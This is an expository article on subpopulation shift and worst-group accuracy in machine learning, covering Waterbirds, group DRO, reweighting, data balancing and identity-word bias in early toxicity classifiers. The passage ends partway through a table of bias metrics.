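# Subpopulation shift and worst-group performance: night driving, toxic comments and the failures that average accuracy hides

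## What subpopulation shift is, and how an average hides a weak group

Machine-learning models learn from examples, and almost every collection of examples mixes different kinds. A set of photographs from car cameras contains day scenes and night scenes. A set of online comments contains some that mention Muslims, some that mention women and many that mention nobody in particular. Each of these subsets is a group, or subpopulation. Subpopulation shift is a change in the groups' proportions between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on.

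The change matters when a model handles one group worse than the others. A driving model trained mostly on daytime footage may recognise pedestrians well in daylight and badly after dark. The poor night performance will hardly lower its overall test score, because the test set contains so few night scenes. A toxicity classifier, a program that flags abusive comments for moderators, can also fail on particular groups. If a large share of the comments that mention gay people in its training data are abusive, it can learn to treat the mention itself as a sign of abuse and flag harmless comments. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets drawn from real applications, reports that a classifier of this kind had 92.2% accuracy on average and 56.0% on its worst group.

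### The same groups in different proportions

The standard formulation comes from the same benchmark. Let $P_g$ be the distribution of examples in group $g$: all the night scenes a camera might record, say, together with their correct labels. Training data and test data are then two weighted sums of the same ingredients:

$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_g q_g^{\text{train}} P_g \qquad\qquad P^{\text{test}} = \sum_g q_g^{\text{test}} P_g$$

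The weights $q_g$ are the groups' shares and add up to one. Under subpopulation shift, the weights differ between the training and test data, but every group in the test data also appears in the training data. The distribution within each group stays the same. *ProME* (2026), a recent method for training without group annotations, states this condition explicitly. Real shifts seldom meet it. For example, a company that moves its cars from Arizona to Norway gets more night driving, but the conditions at night also change.

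Subpopulation shift resembles label shift, in which the proportions of the correct answers change. For instance, more comments might be toxic overall, whoever they mention. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (2026) separates the two because label shift is corrected with weights on labels and subpopulation shift with weights on groups.

The other related problem is domain generalisation, where the test groups never appeared in training. Koh and colleagues give the example of a tumour detector trained on slides from some hospitals and then used at another. They concede that the boundary is blurred, since a group can appear very rarely in training. For example, a driving model trained on footage without snow and tested in snow faces a domain generalisation problem, but if its training footage included three minutes of snow, the problem would formally be subpopulation shift.

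Some researchers also use the term for shifts to groups absent from the training data. *BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) introduced image tasks in which a model learns "dog" from some breeds and is then tested on others. Model accuracy fell by more than 30% in most cases, while human annotators' accuracy fell only a little. The paper also mentions a milder version, in which the training and test groups overlap and only their frequencies differ. Most later work uses the term for this milder version. The distinction matters in practice because nobody can give extra weight in training to a group with no examples.

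### What the average leaves out

Write $\text{Acc}_g$ for the share of group $g$'s test examples that a model classifies correctly. The two figures that matter most are

$$\text{average accuracy} = \sum_g q_g^{\text{test}}\,\text{Acc}_g \qquad\qquad \text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_g \text{Acc}_g$$

The average usually weights each group by its size in the test set. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) instead uses weights from the training data, and Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, also use an "adjusted accuracy" that counts every group equally. One model can therefore have three legitimate "overall" scores, so a reader needs to know which one a paper reports.

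Suppose 95% of the scenes in a driving dataset are day scenes and 5% are night scenes, in both the training and test sets. Engineers are choosing between two models.

| Invented model | Day | Night | Average at 5% night | Average at 50% night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97% | 60% | 95.15% | 78.5% |
| B | 98% | 50% | 95.6% | 74.0% |

Model A's average on the original mixture is 0.95 × 97 + 0.05 × 60, or 95.15%. In cars that spend half their time in the dark, the average drops to 78.5%, although the model's accuracy on each kind of scene has not changed. Model B is right half the time at night, yet it has a higher average than Model A on the original test set. Model A has the higher average once night scenes exceed one in eleven, about 9%.

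With two groups, the change in the average equals the change in the weak group's share times the gap between the groups. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) prove in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* that this holds for any loss. Here the average falls by 0.45 × 37, or 16.65 points. With more groups, the change is at most the total share that moves between groups times the gap between the best and worst groups. So a large shift does no harm if the groups fare equally well, and a large gap goes unnoticed while the proportions stay the same.

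Standard training works on the same arithmetic. Empirical risk minimisation, or ERM, picks the model $f$ with the smallest average loss over the $n$ training examples:

$$\hat f = \arg\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

where $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ its correct label and $\ell$ a penalty for error. That sum splits into group averages weighted by group size. In the invented data, one point of improvement by day is worth as much as nineteen points at night, so a training procedure that moved from model A to model B would be doing exactly what its designers asked. Reweighting and group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) change the request, by counting rare groups for more or by minimising the loss of the worst one.

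Worst-group accuracy can be unreliable when groups are small. A test set of 1,000 scenes with 5% night holds 50 night scenes. At 60% accuracy, the standard error on those 50 scenes is about seven points, so the ten-point difference between models A and B at night could be due to chance. Having more groups makes the problem worse. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025), a benchmark that can generate many groups, points out that the expected minimum of noisy scores falls as the number of groups grows, even if no group is really weaker than another. It proposes scoring the few worst groups together. It is sensible to report the average and worst-group accuracy side by side, as *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) recommends for language models that stand in for human research participants, and to give the number of examples behind each.

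### Three reasons for a weak group

A low score for a group shows that something is wrong, but it has at least three possible explanations, and they call for different fixes.

**Too few examples.** The model has not seen enough of the group to learn what it looks like. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, model a group's expected error as

$$R_g \approx \sigma_g^2\, n_g^{-p} + \tau_g^2\, n^{-q} + \delta_g$$

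where $n_g$ counts the group's own training examples and $n$ counts all of them. The first term shrinks as the group's own data grow, and the second as data of any kind grow, since much of what a model learns about pedestrians by day also helps at night. The exponents $p$ and $q$ set the pace. If $p$ is one half, halving the first term takes four times as many night scenes. The last term, $\delta_g$, is a floor that no quantity of data removes.

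The formula implies that if groups differ only in size, the training mixture with the lowest *average* error contains a larger share of the rare group than the population does. For the invented cars, with $p$ at one half, the best mixture is about 12% night driving, even if only 5% of the driving will be at night.

A model can do badly on a group because it relies on a spurious correlation that fails for that group. A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the label that holds in most of the training data but is not what the task is about. In the toxicity example, the feature is a mention of gay people. Relying on it helps the model label abusive comments correctly but also leads it to label harmless ones as toxic.

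The mathematics of Pan and colleagues shows why standard training takes the bait. They study a classifier with two noisy features, one that reflects the label and one that reflects a second attribute, such as the background of a photograph. In the symmetric case their formula for a group's accuracy reduces to

$$\text{Acc} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m_1 \pm w\, m_2}{\sqrt{m_1 + w^2 m_2}}\right)$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ measure how cleanly each feature reveals its attribute, $w$ is the relative weight that the classifier puts on the second feature, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The sign is plus when the second attribute, here the background, agrees with the label, and minus when it doesn't. With both $m$'s set to 2, a value the paper also uses, a classifier that gives the background no weight ($w = 0$) is 92.1% accurate in every group. If $w$ is raised to one half, accuracy rises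 to 97.1% where the background agrees with the label and falls to 73.6% where it doesn't. If the two agree in 95% of the training data, average accuracy still rises, from 92.1% to 95.9%, and one half is close to the weight that maximizes it.

More data from the same mixture would not fix this, because the formula already assumes a classifier fitted to unlimited data. Rarity alone is not enough to cause it either. If the background carried no information about the label, the best $w$ would be zero however uneven the mixture. Many uneven mixtures also do nearly as well as an even one. Pan and colleagues computed adjusted accuracy across 117,649 training mixtures and found that the top tenth scored 91.8% or more, compared with 92.1% for perfect balance.

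The effect also appears in large pretrained models. Kim and colleagues tested TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data, on simulated data in which a second attribute matched a yes-or-no label 90% of the time. On a test set with groups of equal size, its average accuracy was about 66%, but its accuracy on the worst group was about 31%. Random guessing would score about 50% when the two labels are equally common, so the 31% suggests that the model was relying on a misleading cue.

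A model can do worse on a group because the group is harder to predict or has noisier labels. Some night photographs are too dark to show the pedestrian, and people disagree about how to label some comments. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) split a group's error into variance, which depends on the particular training sample and tends to shrink with more data; bias, which comes from a model too simple to fit the group and can be reduced with a more flexible one; and noise, which remains even for the best possible predictor. The only way they see to reduce noise without making results worse elsewhere is to measure something new, which for the dark photographs might mean using an infrared camera.

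### Telling the causes apart

Comparing a model's night score with its day score doesn't separate the effect of the training data from the difficulty of the scenes. Koh and colleagues give the example of a wheat detector that is trained on European fields and does worse on North American ones. The change of continent may be the reason, or the plants in the new fields may stand closer together and be harder for any detector to tell apart.

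A test-to-test comparison holds the test data fixed and changes the training data. Researchers train a second model on data from the weak group only, in the same quantity as the original training set, and score both models on the same test examples. Suppose the hypothetical model A scores 60% at night, and the second model is trained only on night scenes. If the second model scores 94%, night scenes are learnable and the original training mixture caused model A's low score. If it scores 62%, the problem is in the scenes or their labels, and collecting more night scenes will help little.

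Koh and colleagues ran this test on records of New York's "stop-and-frisk" policy, which they oppose in any form. The task was to predict whether a pedestrian whom police had stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon had one. They set the model to catch 60% of all weapons and measured its precision, the share of flagged pedestrians who were armed. Precision was 0.362 for White pedestrians and 0.135 for Black pedestrians. A second model, trained on the same number of stops but only of Black pedestrians, did no better for them, at 0.131. The weak groups were not rare, since Black and Hispanic pedestrians made up more than 90% of the stops. Koh and colleagues conclude that the data are noisier for some groups, possibly because of the biased policing that produced them. Part of the gap may also arise because Black pedestrians stopped on this suspicion were five times less likely than White ones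 to have a weapon, and precision tends to fall when fewer people are armed.

A good score for the second model does not distinguish scarcity from spurious correlation, because training on data from one group removes both. Two further experiments can separate them. Doubling the dataset while keeping its proportions eases scarcity but leaves the correlation intact. Discarding day scenes while keeping every night scene weakens the correlation without easing scarcity, so if night accuracy rises despite the smaller dataset, the model had been learning something false from the day scenes. Another possible explanation is that the model is too simple to fit both groups at once, which a single model that does well on both would rule out.

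The comparison can mislead in two ways, both of which matter for toxicity classifiers. First, it depends on how the group is defined. "Non-toxic comments that mention Muslims" works as a group for measuring accuracy, but a model trained only on those comments would learn to predict "non-toxic" every time and score 100%. The second model therefore has to train on all comments that mention Muslims, both toxic and non-toxic. Second, accuracy only measures agreement with the labels. Random labelling errors lower the score, as they should. But if annotators consistently mark one group's harmless comments as toxic, a model trained on their labels will reproduce the mistake and still score highly.

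The larger obstacle is that a fair test-to-test comparison needs as many labelled examples from the weak group as the original training set has in total, and a shortage of such examples is often why the question arises. Koh and colleagues did not manage this comparison for any of the ten datasets in their benchmark. Where they could, they trained on a mix of the original data and data from the test distribution. On satellite images of land use, this raised accuracy in the worst region from 32.3% to 48.6%, so the difficulty of the images did not fully explain the low accuracy. For the toxic comments, they had only the gap between the average and the worst group, which does not control for how difficult the comments are.

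A group can be both rare and weak without the rarity causing the weakness. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, tested whether more data from a group improves a model's performance on it, using medical images, coloured digits and online comments. They trained pretrained models further on datasets of constant size, raising one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. A skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if this further training had included none of them. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not its further training had included any. Neither a group's rarity in the original data nor its poor initial score reliably predicted whether more of its own data would help. They suggest that extra data help when the pretrained model already represents the two groups differently internally,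 and make little difference when it represents them alike.

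## Waterbirds: a controlled experiment on a misleading background

In most real datasets, a group with low accuracy differs from the others in several ways at once, so it is hard to separate the causes. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, an image dataset in which the researchers deliberately created a misleading correlation between the type of bird and the background. They built it to test whether a classifier would learn to recognise the birds or the scenery behind them.

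The researchers started with a collection of bird photographs that includes species names and masks marking each bird's pixels. They labeled seabirds, such as gulls and pelicans, and waterfowl, such as mallards and grebes, as "waterbirds" and all other species as "landbirds". They cut out each bird and pasted it onto either a water background (an ocean or lake) or a land background (a bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class were placed on the matching background and 5% on the other. *ExMap* (2024), a later paper on the same problem, lists the resulting group sizes.

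| Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% |

A classifier that labelled images by background alone, choosing "waterbird" whenever it detected water, would be right on 4,555 of these 4,795 images (95.0%) but wrong on every image in the two small groups. A classifier that ignored the background and correctly labelled 92% of the images in every group would have a lower average accuracy.

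In the test set, each class appears equally often on land and on water, which gives enough waterbirds on land to measure accuracy for that group. Sagawa and colleagues calculated average accuracy by weighting the four groups' accuracies by their shares of the training data. Their averages therefore estimate accuracy on data where backgrounds match birds as often as they did in training.

### What standard training learned

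The network was a ResNet-50, a common image classifier of the time, pretrained on a large general collection of photographs. After 300 passes through Waterbirds with ordinary settings, its accuracy on new images was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. It classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, but what it learned from those 56 evidently did not carry over to new ones. With so few exceptions, a network can rely on the background for most images and memorise the rest from incidental details, such as the shape of a particular branch.

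A much shorter run suggests that the network learns to rely on the background first. After one pass through the training data, it scored 93.8% on average and 6.7% on its worst group, close to the 95% and 0% for a rule that uses only the background.

The network does learn about birds, however. Its last layer classifies an image using a weighted sum of features computed by the earlier layers. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, 2022) kept the earlier layers of a conventionally trained network fixed and retrained only the last one, on a small set of images in which the background did not predict the bird. A ResNet-50 retrained this way reaches 92.9% accuracy on its worst group and 94.2% on average, according to figures compiled in *$A^2$* (2026), a paper on how image networks locate objects. The earlier layers had already learned the features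 needed to tell the birds apart, but the original last layer gave the background too much weight.

Standard training encourages some reliance on the background because it raises average accuracy as long as the mixture stays the same, as the formula of Pan and colleagues showed. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) measures this reliance by keeping the background of an image, swapping in an unrelated object, and calculating how strongly the model's output still varies with the original label. For linear regression, it proves a trade-off between this reliance and the error on new data from the same mixture.

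### Reweighting and group DRO

Sagawa and colleagues compared two remedies. Both need a group label for every training image, though not for the images the model later classifies. (Some methods need no group labels in training, and the SubpopBench comparison later includes several.)

Reweighting gives each training image a weight inversely proportional to the size of its group. Sagawa and colleagues did this by drawing images from the four groups equally often, so each image of a waterbird on land was used about 62 times as often as each image of a landbird on land. The weights depend only on group size, so they stay fixed even if one group is much harder to classify than another.

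Group DRO adjusts the weights during training. It looks for the model parameters $\theta$ that make the loss of the worst group as small as possible:

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta) \qquad\text{where}\qquad L_g(\theta) = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big)$$

Here $L_g$ is the average loss over the $n_g$ training examples of group $g$. The same objective can be written with a set of group weights $q_g$ that are never negative and add up to one:

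$$\min_\theta \max_q \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta)$$

The two forms are equal because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term, and it reaches that term when all the weight is on the worst group. The second form also links group DRO to subpopulation shift. If the $q_g$ are the groups' shares in a future test set, group DRO trains the model for the least favourable mixture of the known groups.

An earlier algorithm for this problem switched to whichever group had the highest loss at each step, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Theirs shifts the weights gradually. At each step, it multiplies every group's weight by the exponential of that group's loss, scaled by a step size $\eta_q$, and then divides by the total so that the weights again add up to one:

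$$q_g' = q_g^{(t-1)}\exp\!\big(\eta_q L_g(\theta^{(t-1)})\big) \qquad\qquad q_g^{(t)} = \frac{q_g'}{\sum_h q_h'}$$

The model then takes an ordinary gradient step on the loss, using the new weights and its own step size $\eta_\theta$:

$$\theta^{(t)} = \theta^{(t-1)} - \eta_\theta \sum_g q_g^{(t)}\,\nabla L_g(\theta^{(t-1)})$$

In these equations, the algorithm measures every group at every step. The published version instead processes one example at a time, raises only the weight of that example's group, and then renormalises the weights.

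If two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.2 and 1.2, a step size $\eta_q$ of 0.5 changes the first weight to $0.5 \times e^{0.1} = 0.553$ and the second to $0.5 \times e^{0.6} = 0.911$. Dividing by their sum, 1.464, gives weights of 0.378 and 0.622. The model step then uses 0.378 times the first group's gradient plus 0.622 times the second's. If the losses stayed the same, the second group's weight would be 0.731 after two updates and 0.993 after ten. If the model improved on the second group until the two losses were equal, the weights would stop changing.

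The extra work adds less than 5% to the training time. For convex losses, where training can't get stuck in a local minimum worse than the best solution, Sagawa and colleagues prove that the expected error of the solution shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of steps. The guarantee does not cover the experiments, because they use neural networks, which have non-convex losses.

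In the convex case, there is always a fixed weighting of the groups that leads to the group DRO solution. In the non-convex case, there may be no such weighting. The paper gives an example with two data points in which every fixed weighting leads to a solution with a worst loss of 1.0, while group DRO leads to a compromise with a worst loss of 0.6.

### When the network fits every training image

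The table gives the results of Sagawa and colleagues on Waterbirds, with average accuracy first and worst-group accuracy second.

| Training method | Ordinary settings | Strong penalty | One pass only | Best setting found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 97.3 / 60.0 | 95.7 / 21.3 | 93.8 / 6.7 | 97.0 / 63.7 |
| Reweighting | not reported | not reported | not reported | 95.1 / 88.0 |
| Group DRO | 97.4 / 76.9 | 96.6 / 84.6 | 93.2 / 86.0 | 93.5 / 91.4 |

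The penalty is L2, which adds a constant times the sum of the squared parameters to the loss. The "strong" penalty used a constant 10,000 times the usual one. For the last column, the researchers tried several penalties and stopping times and kept the model with the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set, which is a separate set of images used to choose between models.

Under ordinary settings, a large network fits every training image, and the loss is close to zero in every group. The average loss, the worst group's loss and any weighted combination are then close to zero too. The same network therefore nearly minimizes all three objectives, even if it misclassifies 40% of new waterbirds on land. When the losses are zero, the group DRO update multiplies every weight by one, and the gradients vanish as well.

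Sagawa and colleagues conclude that group DRO does no better than standard training in this situation. That is true of their second image dataset, CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities and blond men are the rare group. Both methods scored 41.1% on the worst group. The conclusion is too strong for Waterbirds, where group DRO scored 76.9% and standard training 60.0%. Group DRO's weights had presumably influenced the network somewhat before the losses vanished.

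The effect of reweighting fades in a similar way. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) reports experiments with weight ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights made a clear difference early in training, but after enough passes through the data, most of the networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones. An L2 penalty restored part of the effect, but dropout, another common form of regularisation, did not.

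A strong penalty or early stopping prevents the network from fitting every training image, so the objective determines which ones it gets wrong. With the strong penalty, standard training fitted the large groups at the expense of the small ones. In its worst group, it classified only 35.7% of the training images and 21.3% of the test images correctly. Group DRO with the same penalty classified 97.5% of the training images and 84.6% of the test images in its worst group correctly. Regularisation alone therefore made the problem far worse, and it helped only when combined with an objective that prioritises the worst group.

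The penalised group DRO model still overfitted small groups more than large ones. Its test accuracy was 15.4 points below its training accuracy for the smallest group and 1.0 point below for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $C$ is a constant to tune. At their best value, $C = 2$, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so the algorithm keeps giving weight to the small group after its training loss is low. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

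At the best settings, group DRO led reweighting by 3.4 points, but with standard errors of 1.1 and 1.3, this lead is only suggestive. The evidence for group DRO was stronger on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which words like "never" misleadingly signal a contradiction. Group DRO scored 77.7% on the worst group, compared with 66.4% for standard training. Reweighting scored 64.8%, slightly worse than standard training.

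### Larger networks and discarded data

In a 2020 follow-up, Sagawa and other colleagues found that as a model grows well past the size it needs to fit its training data, its average error can keep falling while its error on the rare groups rises, even with reweighting. Simulations and experiments on two image datasets suggested that this depends on how far the majority groups outnumber the minority groups and how clear a signal the spurious feature gives.

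Their explanation, which they worked out for linear models, is that a model with room to fit everything tends towards the solution that requires it to memorise the fewest examples. As a rough illustration, a model that uses the background in Waterbirds has 240 exceptions to memorise. If a model that uses the bird still got 6% of the images wrong because of odd poses or poor photographs (the 6% is invented), it would have 288 to memorise, so using the background would require less memorising.

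Discarding images at random until every group has 56 leaves 224 images. The background rule fails on 112 of them, while reading the bird fails on about 13, so training now favours the bird over the background. Reweighting doesn't change how many images each rule gets wrong in the full dataset, because an image that counts 62 times is still one image to memorise. The weights can make a difference for a smaller model, which lacks the spare capacity to memorise hundreds of exceptions.

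Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, ran a version of the follow-up's simulation. Each example had a core feature that reflected the task, a spurious feature that agreed with the label 90% of the time, and 1,200 features of pure noise. A classifier using only the core feature would have misclassified about one example in a hundred billion. A model trained in the standard way still relied on the spurious feature, which was quicker to learn because it had four times the scale, and used the noise to memorise the examples where that feature disagreed with the label. Discarding majority examples fixed this, but reweighting did so only if training stopped at the right moment. Since the core feature left almost nothing to memorise, the number of exceptions to each feature can't fully explain which one the model relies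 on, and how easily a feature is learned also matters.

If a straight boundary can separate the classes, logistic regression without regularisation converges to the boundary with the widest margin. Only the examples nearest to that boundary determine where it lies, so giving examples more weight does not move it, though deleting them can. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that, for widest-margin classifiers, cutting all groups to equal size lowers the worst group's error when the features have heavy tails (extreme values are fairly common). Without this cut, a larger group has more influence on the boundary because it contains more extreme examples.

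Deep networks behave much as the linear theory predicts. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues tested the methods on four datasets, including Waterbirds and CelebA, and tuned each method with 50 random combinations of settings. Discarding and reweighting had almost the same average worst-group accuracy across the datasets, at 78.8% and 78.4%. When they restricted the comparison to weakly regularised models trained without early stopping, worst-group accuracy fell by 1.5 points for discarding, 10.3 for group DRO and 12 for reweighting.

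Their tuned scores on Waterbirds alone also change the picture from 2019.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy, ± standard deviation over five runs |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 85.5 ± 1.0 |
| Reweighting groups | 87.6 ± 1.6 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 ± 3.4 |
| Discarding down to equal groups | 89.1 ± 1.1 |

The best method here trained on 224 images, less than 5% of the dataset. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues suggest that either the benchmarks are too easy or reweighting makes poor use of the data it keeps.

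Sagawa and colleagues originally reported 63.7% worst-group accuracy for standard training with the same type of network, 27.7 points behind group DRO. A wider search over learning rates, batch sizes and stopping times reduced the gap to 1.6 points, well within the noise. That search still needed group labels, because it picked the model with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set. When Youbi Idrissi and colleagues picked by average accuracy instead, standard training lost 15.6 points across the four datasets. The Waterbirds validation set is also unusually helpful for tuning, since each class in it has as many birds on land as on water. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that they could arrange this only because they made the images themselves, and that tuning on a skewed validation set would be harder and noisier.

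When training data is discarded, both the group proportions and the choice of images within each group matter. *Mind the Tail* (2026) describes a method for choosing which training images to keep, and tests these two factors separately on Waterbirds. Random selection gave a worst-group accuracy of 52.3%. Matching the group mixture of the paper's own method, which favours images where bird and background disagree, raised this to 63.7%. With the mixture held fixed, keeping the easy images in each group gave 64.0%, but keeping the difficult ones gave 52.2%. A poor choice of images could therefore cancel the benefit of the better mixture.

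### Waterbirds with newer models

Most of the results so far come from a type of network that was already several years old in 2019. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) tested SigLIP 2, a 2025 model trained on images paired with text. They trained it with the usual 95% match between bird and background, and also with a 100% match, which leaves the two small groups out of the training data. Their test set has four equal-sized groups, so only their worst-group figures can be compared directly with the earlier ones.

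| SigLIP 2 on Waterbirds | 95% match: average / worst | 100% match: average / worst |
|---|---|---|
| No training on Waterbirds | 72.4 / 50.9 | 72.4 / 50.9 |
| Standard training, last layer only | 83.6 / 67.4 | 63.2 / 21.9 |
| Standard training, whole network | 86.9 / 70.3 | 59.2 / 19.4 |
| Kirichenko's last-layer retraining | 94.6 / 92.2 | not reported |
| Zaazou and Thomas's method | 95.3 / 93.2 | 95.6 / 92.7 |

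SigLIP 2, a newer model, still has this weakness. With standard training, it scores about 70% on its worst group, a little above the 2019 result and well below the carefully tuned ResNet-50 of 2021. Last-layer retraining again raises this score above 90%. Without the 5% of exceptions in the training set, the worst-group score of a conventionally trained last layer drops from 67.4% to 21.9%. This version, in which every training background matches the bird, is strictly a domain generalisation problem.

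Zaazou and Thomas trace the weakness to how such models represent images. SigLIP 2 represents each image as a list of numbers. The list for a bird in a forest is close to the sum of the lists for the bird and the forest, so any classifier trained on these lists can still use the background. To fix this, they paste one object onto many random backgrounds and average the resulting lists, which suppresses the background information. They then train the network to produce that average whichever background the object appears on.

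The scores in the last row somewhat overstate the method's benefit, because the extra training images combine birds and scenes from the same two collections used to build Waterbirds. As a control, Zaazou and Thomas trained a network on the same composites with ordinary class labels. It scored 88.3% on its worst group at a 95% match and 76.8% at 100%. Most of the gain over standard training therefore came from training on birds against random backgrounds, and the averaging added 5 points at a 95% match and 16 at 100%.

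Larger pretrained models can do better on the worst group. *$A^2$* reports results for DINOv2, a family of image models from 2023 that learned without labels. When each picture was cropped to its centre, the smallest version (21 million parameters) scored 78.7% on the worst group and the largest (1.1 billion) scored 94.9%. However, the birds in Waterbirds tend to sit in the middle of the picture, so this crop removes much of the misleading background. With random crops, the smallest version scored 32.4%. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) also finds that larger pretrained models generally have higher worst-group accuracy, but only when the training suitably balances the classes. These results need not contradict the 2020 follow-up, which concerned the extra capacity to memorise a fixed training set, because a larger pretrained model also has features that it learned from other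 data.

A single score for standard training on Waterbirds is hard to interpret without knowing the training setup. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) retrained only the last layer of several networks on Waterbirds and CelebA, and standard training's worst-group accuracy ranged from 20% to 84%. The methods designed to protect weak groups averaged between 63% and 95%.

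Waterbirds is also convenient because the misleading feature occupies its own part of the picture. Zaazou and Thomas acknowledge that their method depends on this and would not work on CelebA, where the misleading feature is part of the face.

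## Identity words in the first public toxicity classifiers

A word can mislead a text classifier much as a forest or a lake misleads an image classifier in Waterbirds. Perspective, a public service that scored comments from 0 to 1 for toxicity, had this problem from the start. The Conversation AI team at Jigsaw, a unit of Google's parent company Alphabet, built it. According to Google's teaching page *Pinpointing the Bias*, the model did well on its test data, and the team also audited the human raters' labels. Users then discovered that the model gave high toxicity scores to harmless comments containing identity words.

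Engadget reported that "I am a gay black woman" got a toxicity score of 87%, while "I am a man" got one of the lowest scores. Vasserman's Jigsaw slides, *Conversation—AI*, list a score of 0.82 for "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today".

### How often the words appeared in toxic comments

*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) traced the problem to the training data. The dataset had 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's Talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Raters had marked a comment as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that people would be likely to leave the discussion. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments.

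The table's last column converts such figures into the percentage of comments containing each word that were toxic. The conversion assumes that 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the test set. The results are approximate because the published percentages are rounded.

| Word | Share of toxic comments containing it | Share of all comments containing it | Implied toxic share |
|---|---|---|---|
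| gay | 3% | 0.50% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 11% |
| bisexual | 0.01% | 0.03% | 3% |

A model that treated "gay" as a sign of toxicity would be right more often than not on comments containing the word. The harmless ones make up only about 0.2% of the data, so misclassifying them would barely lower average accuracy on an ordinary test set.

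### Adding harmless text

Dixon and colleagues rebalanced the training data by adding harmless text that contained the affected words. For each word, they added enough to lower the toxic share of comments containing it to the rate for the whole dataset. They did this separately for each range of comment lengths, because toxic comments tend to be short and their network was sensitive to length. Without the split by length, "gay" alone would need about 3,200 new examples.

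Harmless comments containing these words were scarce, so the researchers took passages from Wikipedia articles and assumed they were non-toxic. Raters confirmed this for 99.5% of a sample of 1,000. The researchers added 4,620 passages, equal to 3.6% of the original dataset. As a control, they trained another model with 4,620 randomly chosen Wikipedia passages. They trained each version ten times.

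The test sentences for the models came from templates such as "I am \<identity\>" (non-toxic) and "I hate all \<identity\>" (toxic), filled in with a range of identity words. This produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Because every word appeared in the same sentences, any difference in error rates between words must come from the words themselves.

| Measure | Original data | Random passages added | Passages with identity words added |
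|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |
| AUC, template sentences | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |
| Differences in false-positive rate, summed | 74.13 | 77.72 | 52.94 |
| Differences in false-negative rate, summed | 36.73 | 36.91 | 30.73 |

AUC is the chance that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random harmless one. The third row sums the gaps between each word's false-positive rate (the share of harmless sentences flagged) and the overall rate. The published figures exceed 50, the maximum for one model tested on 50 words, so they presumably add up all ten training runs. In that case, the average gap fell from about 15 percentage points to 11.

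The random passages did not help, so the improvement came from the words in the added text, not the amount of it. This is good evidence that the skewed data caused part of the problem. But more than two-thirds of the variation in false-positive rates remained, possibly because an encyclopedia article about gay people is written very differently from a comment by someone who says they are gay.

The harm from such errors depends on how a website uses the scores. Dixon and colleagues point out that deleting high-scoring comments makes it harder to discuss gay people on the site. If moderators instead review the highest-scoring comments first and publish the acceptable ones, harmless comments containing "gay" may appear sooner than others.

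### Measuring the order of the scores

Perspective gave each comment a score, and each website chose its own threshold for acting on it, so Jigsaw wanted measures that did not depend on a threshold. One is AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). If every toxic comment is paired with every harmless one, AUC is the share of pairs in which the toxic comment has the higher score. A perfect ordering gives an AUC of 1.0, and random scores give about 0.5.

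Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, adapted it to groups by restricting which comments go into the pairs. They call comments that mention a given identity the subgroup and all others the background. "Positive" means toxic and "negative" means harmless.

| Measure | Harmless comments from | Toxic comments from | What a low value indicates |
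|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | subgroup | subgroup | The model confuses harmless and toxic comments within the subgroup |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | subgroup | background | Harmless comments that mention the identity score too high, so false positives are likely |
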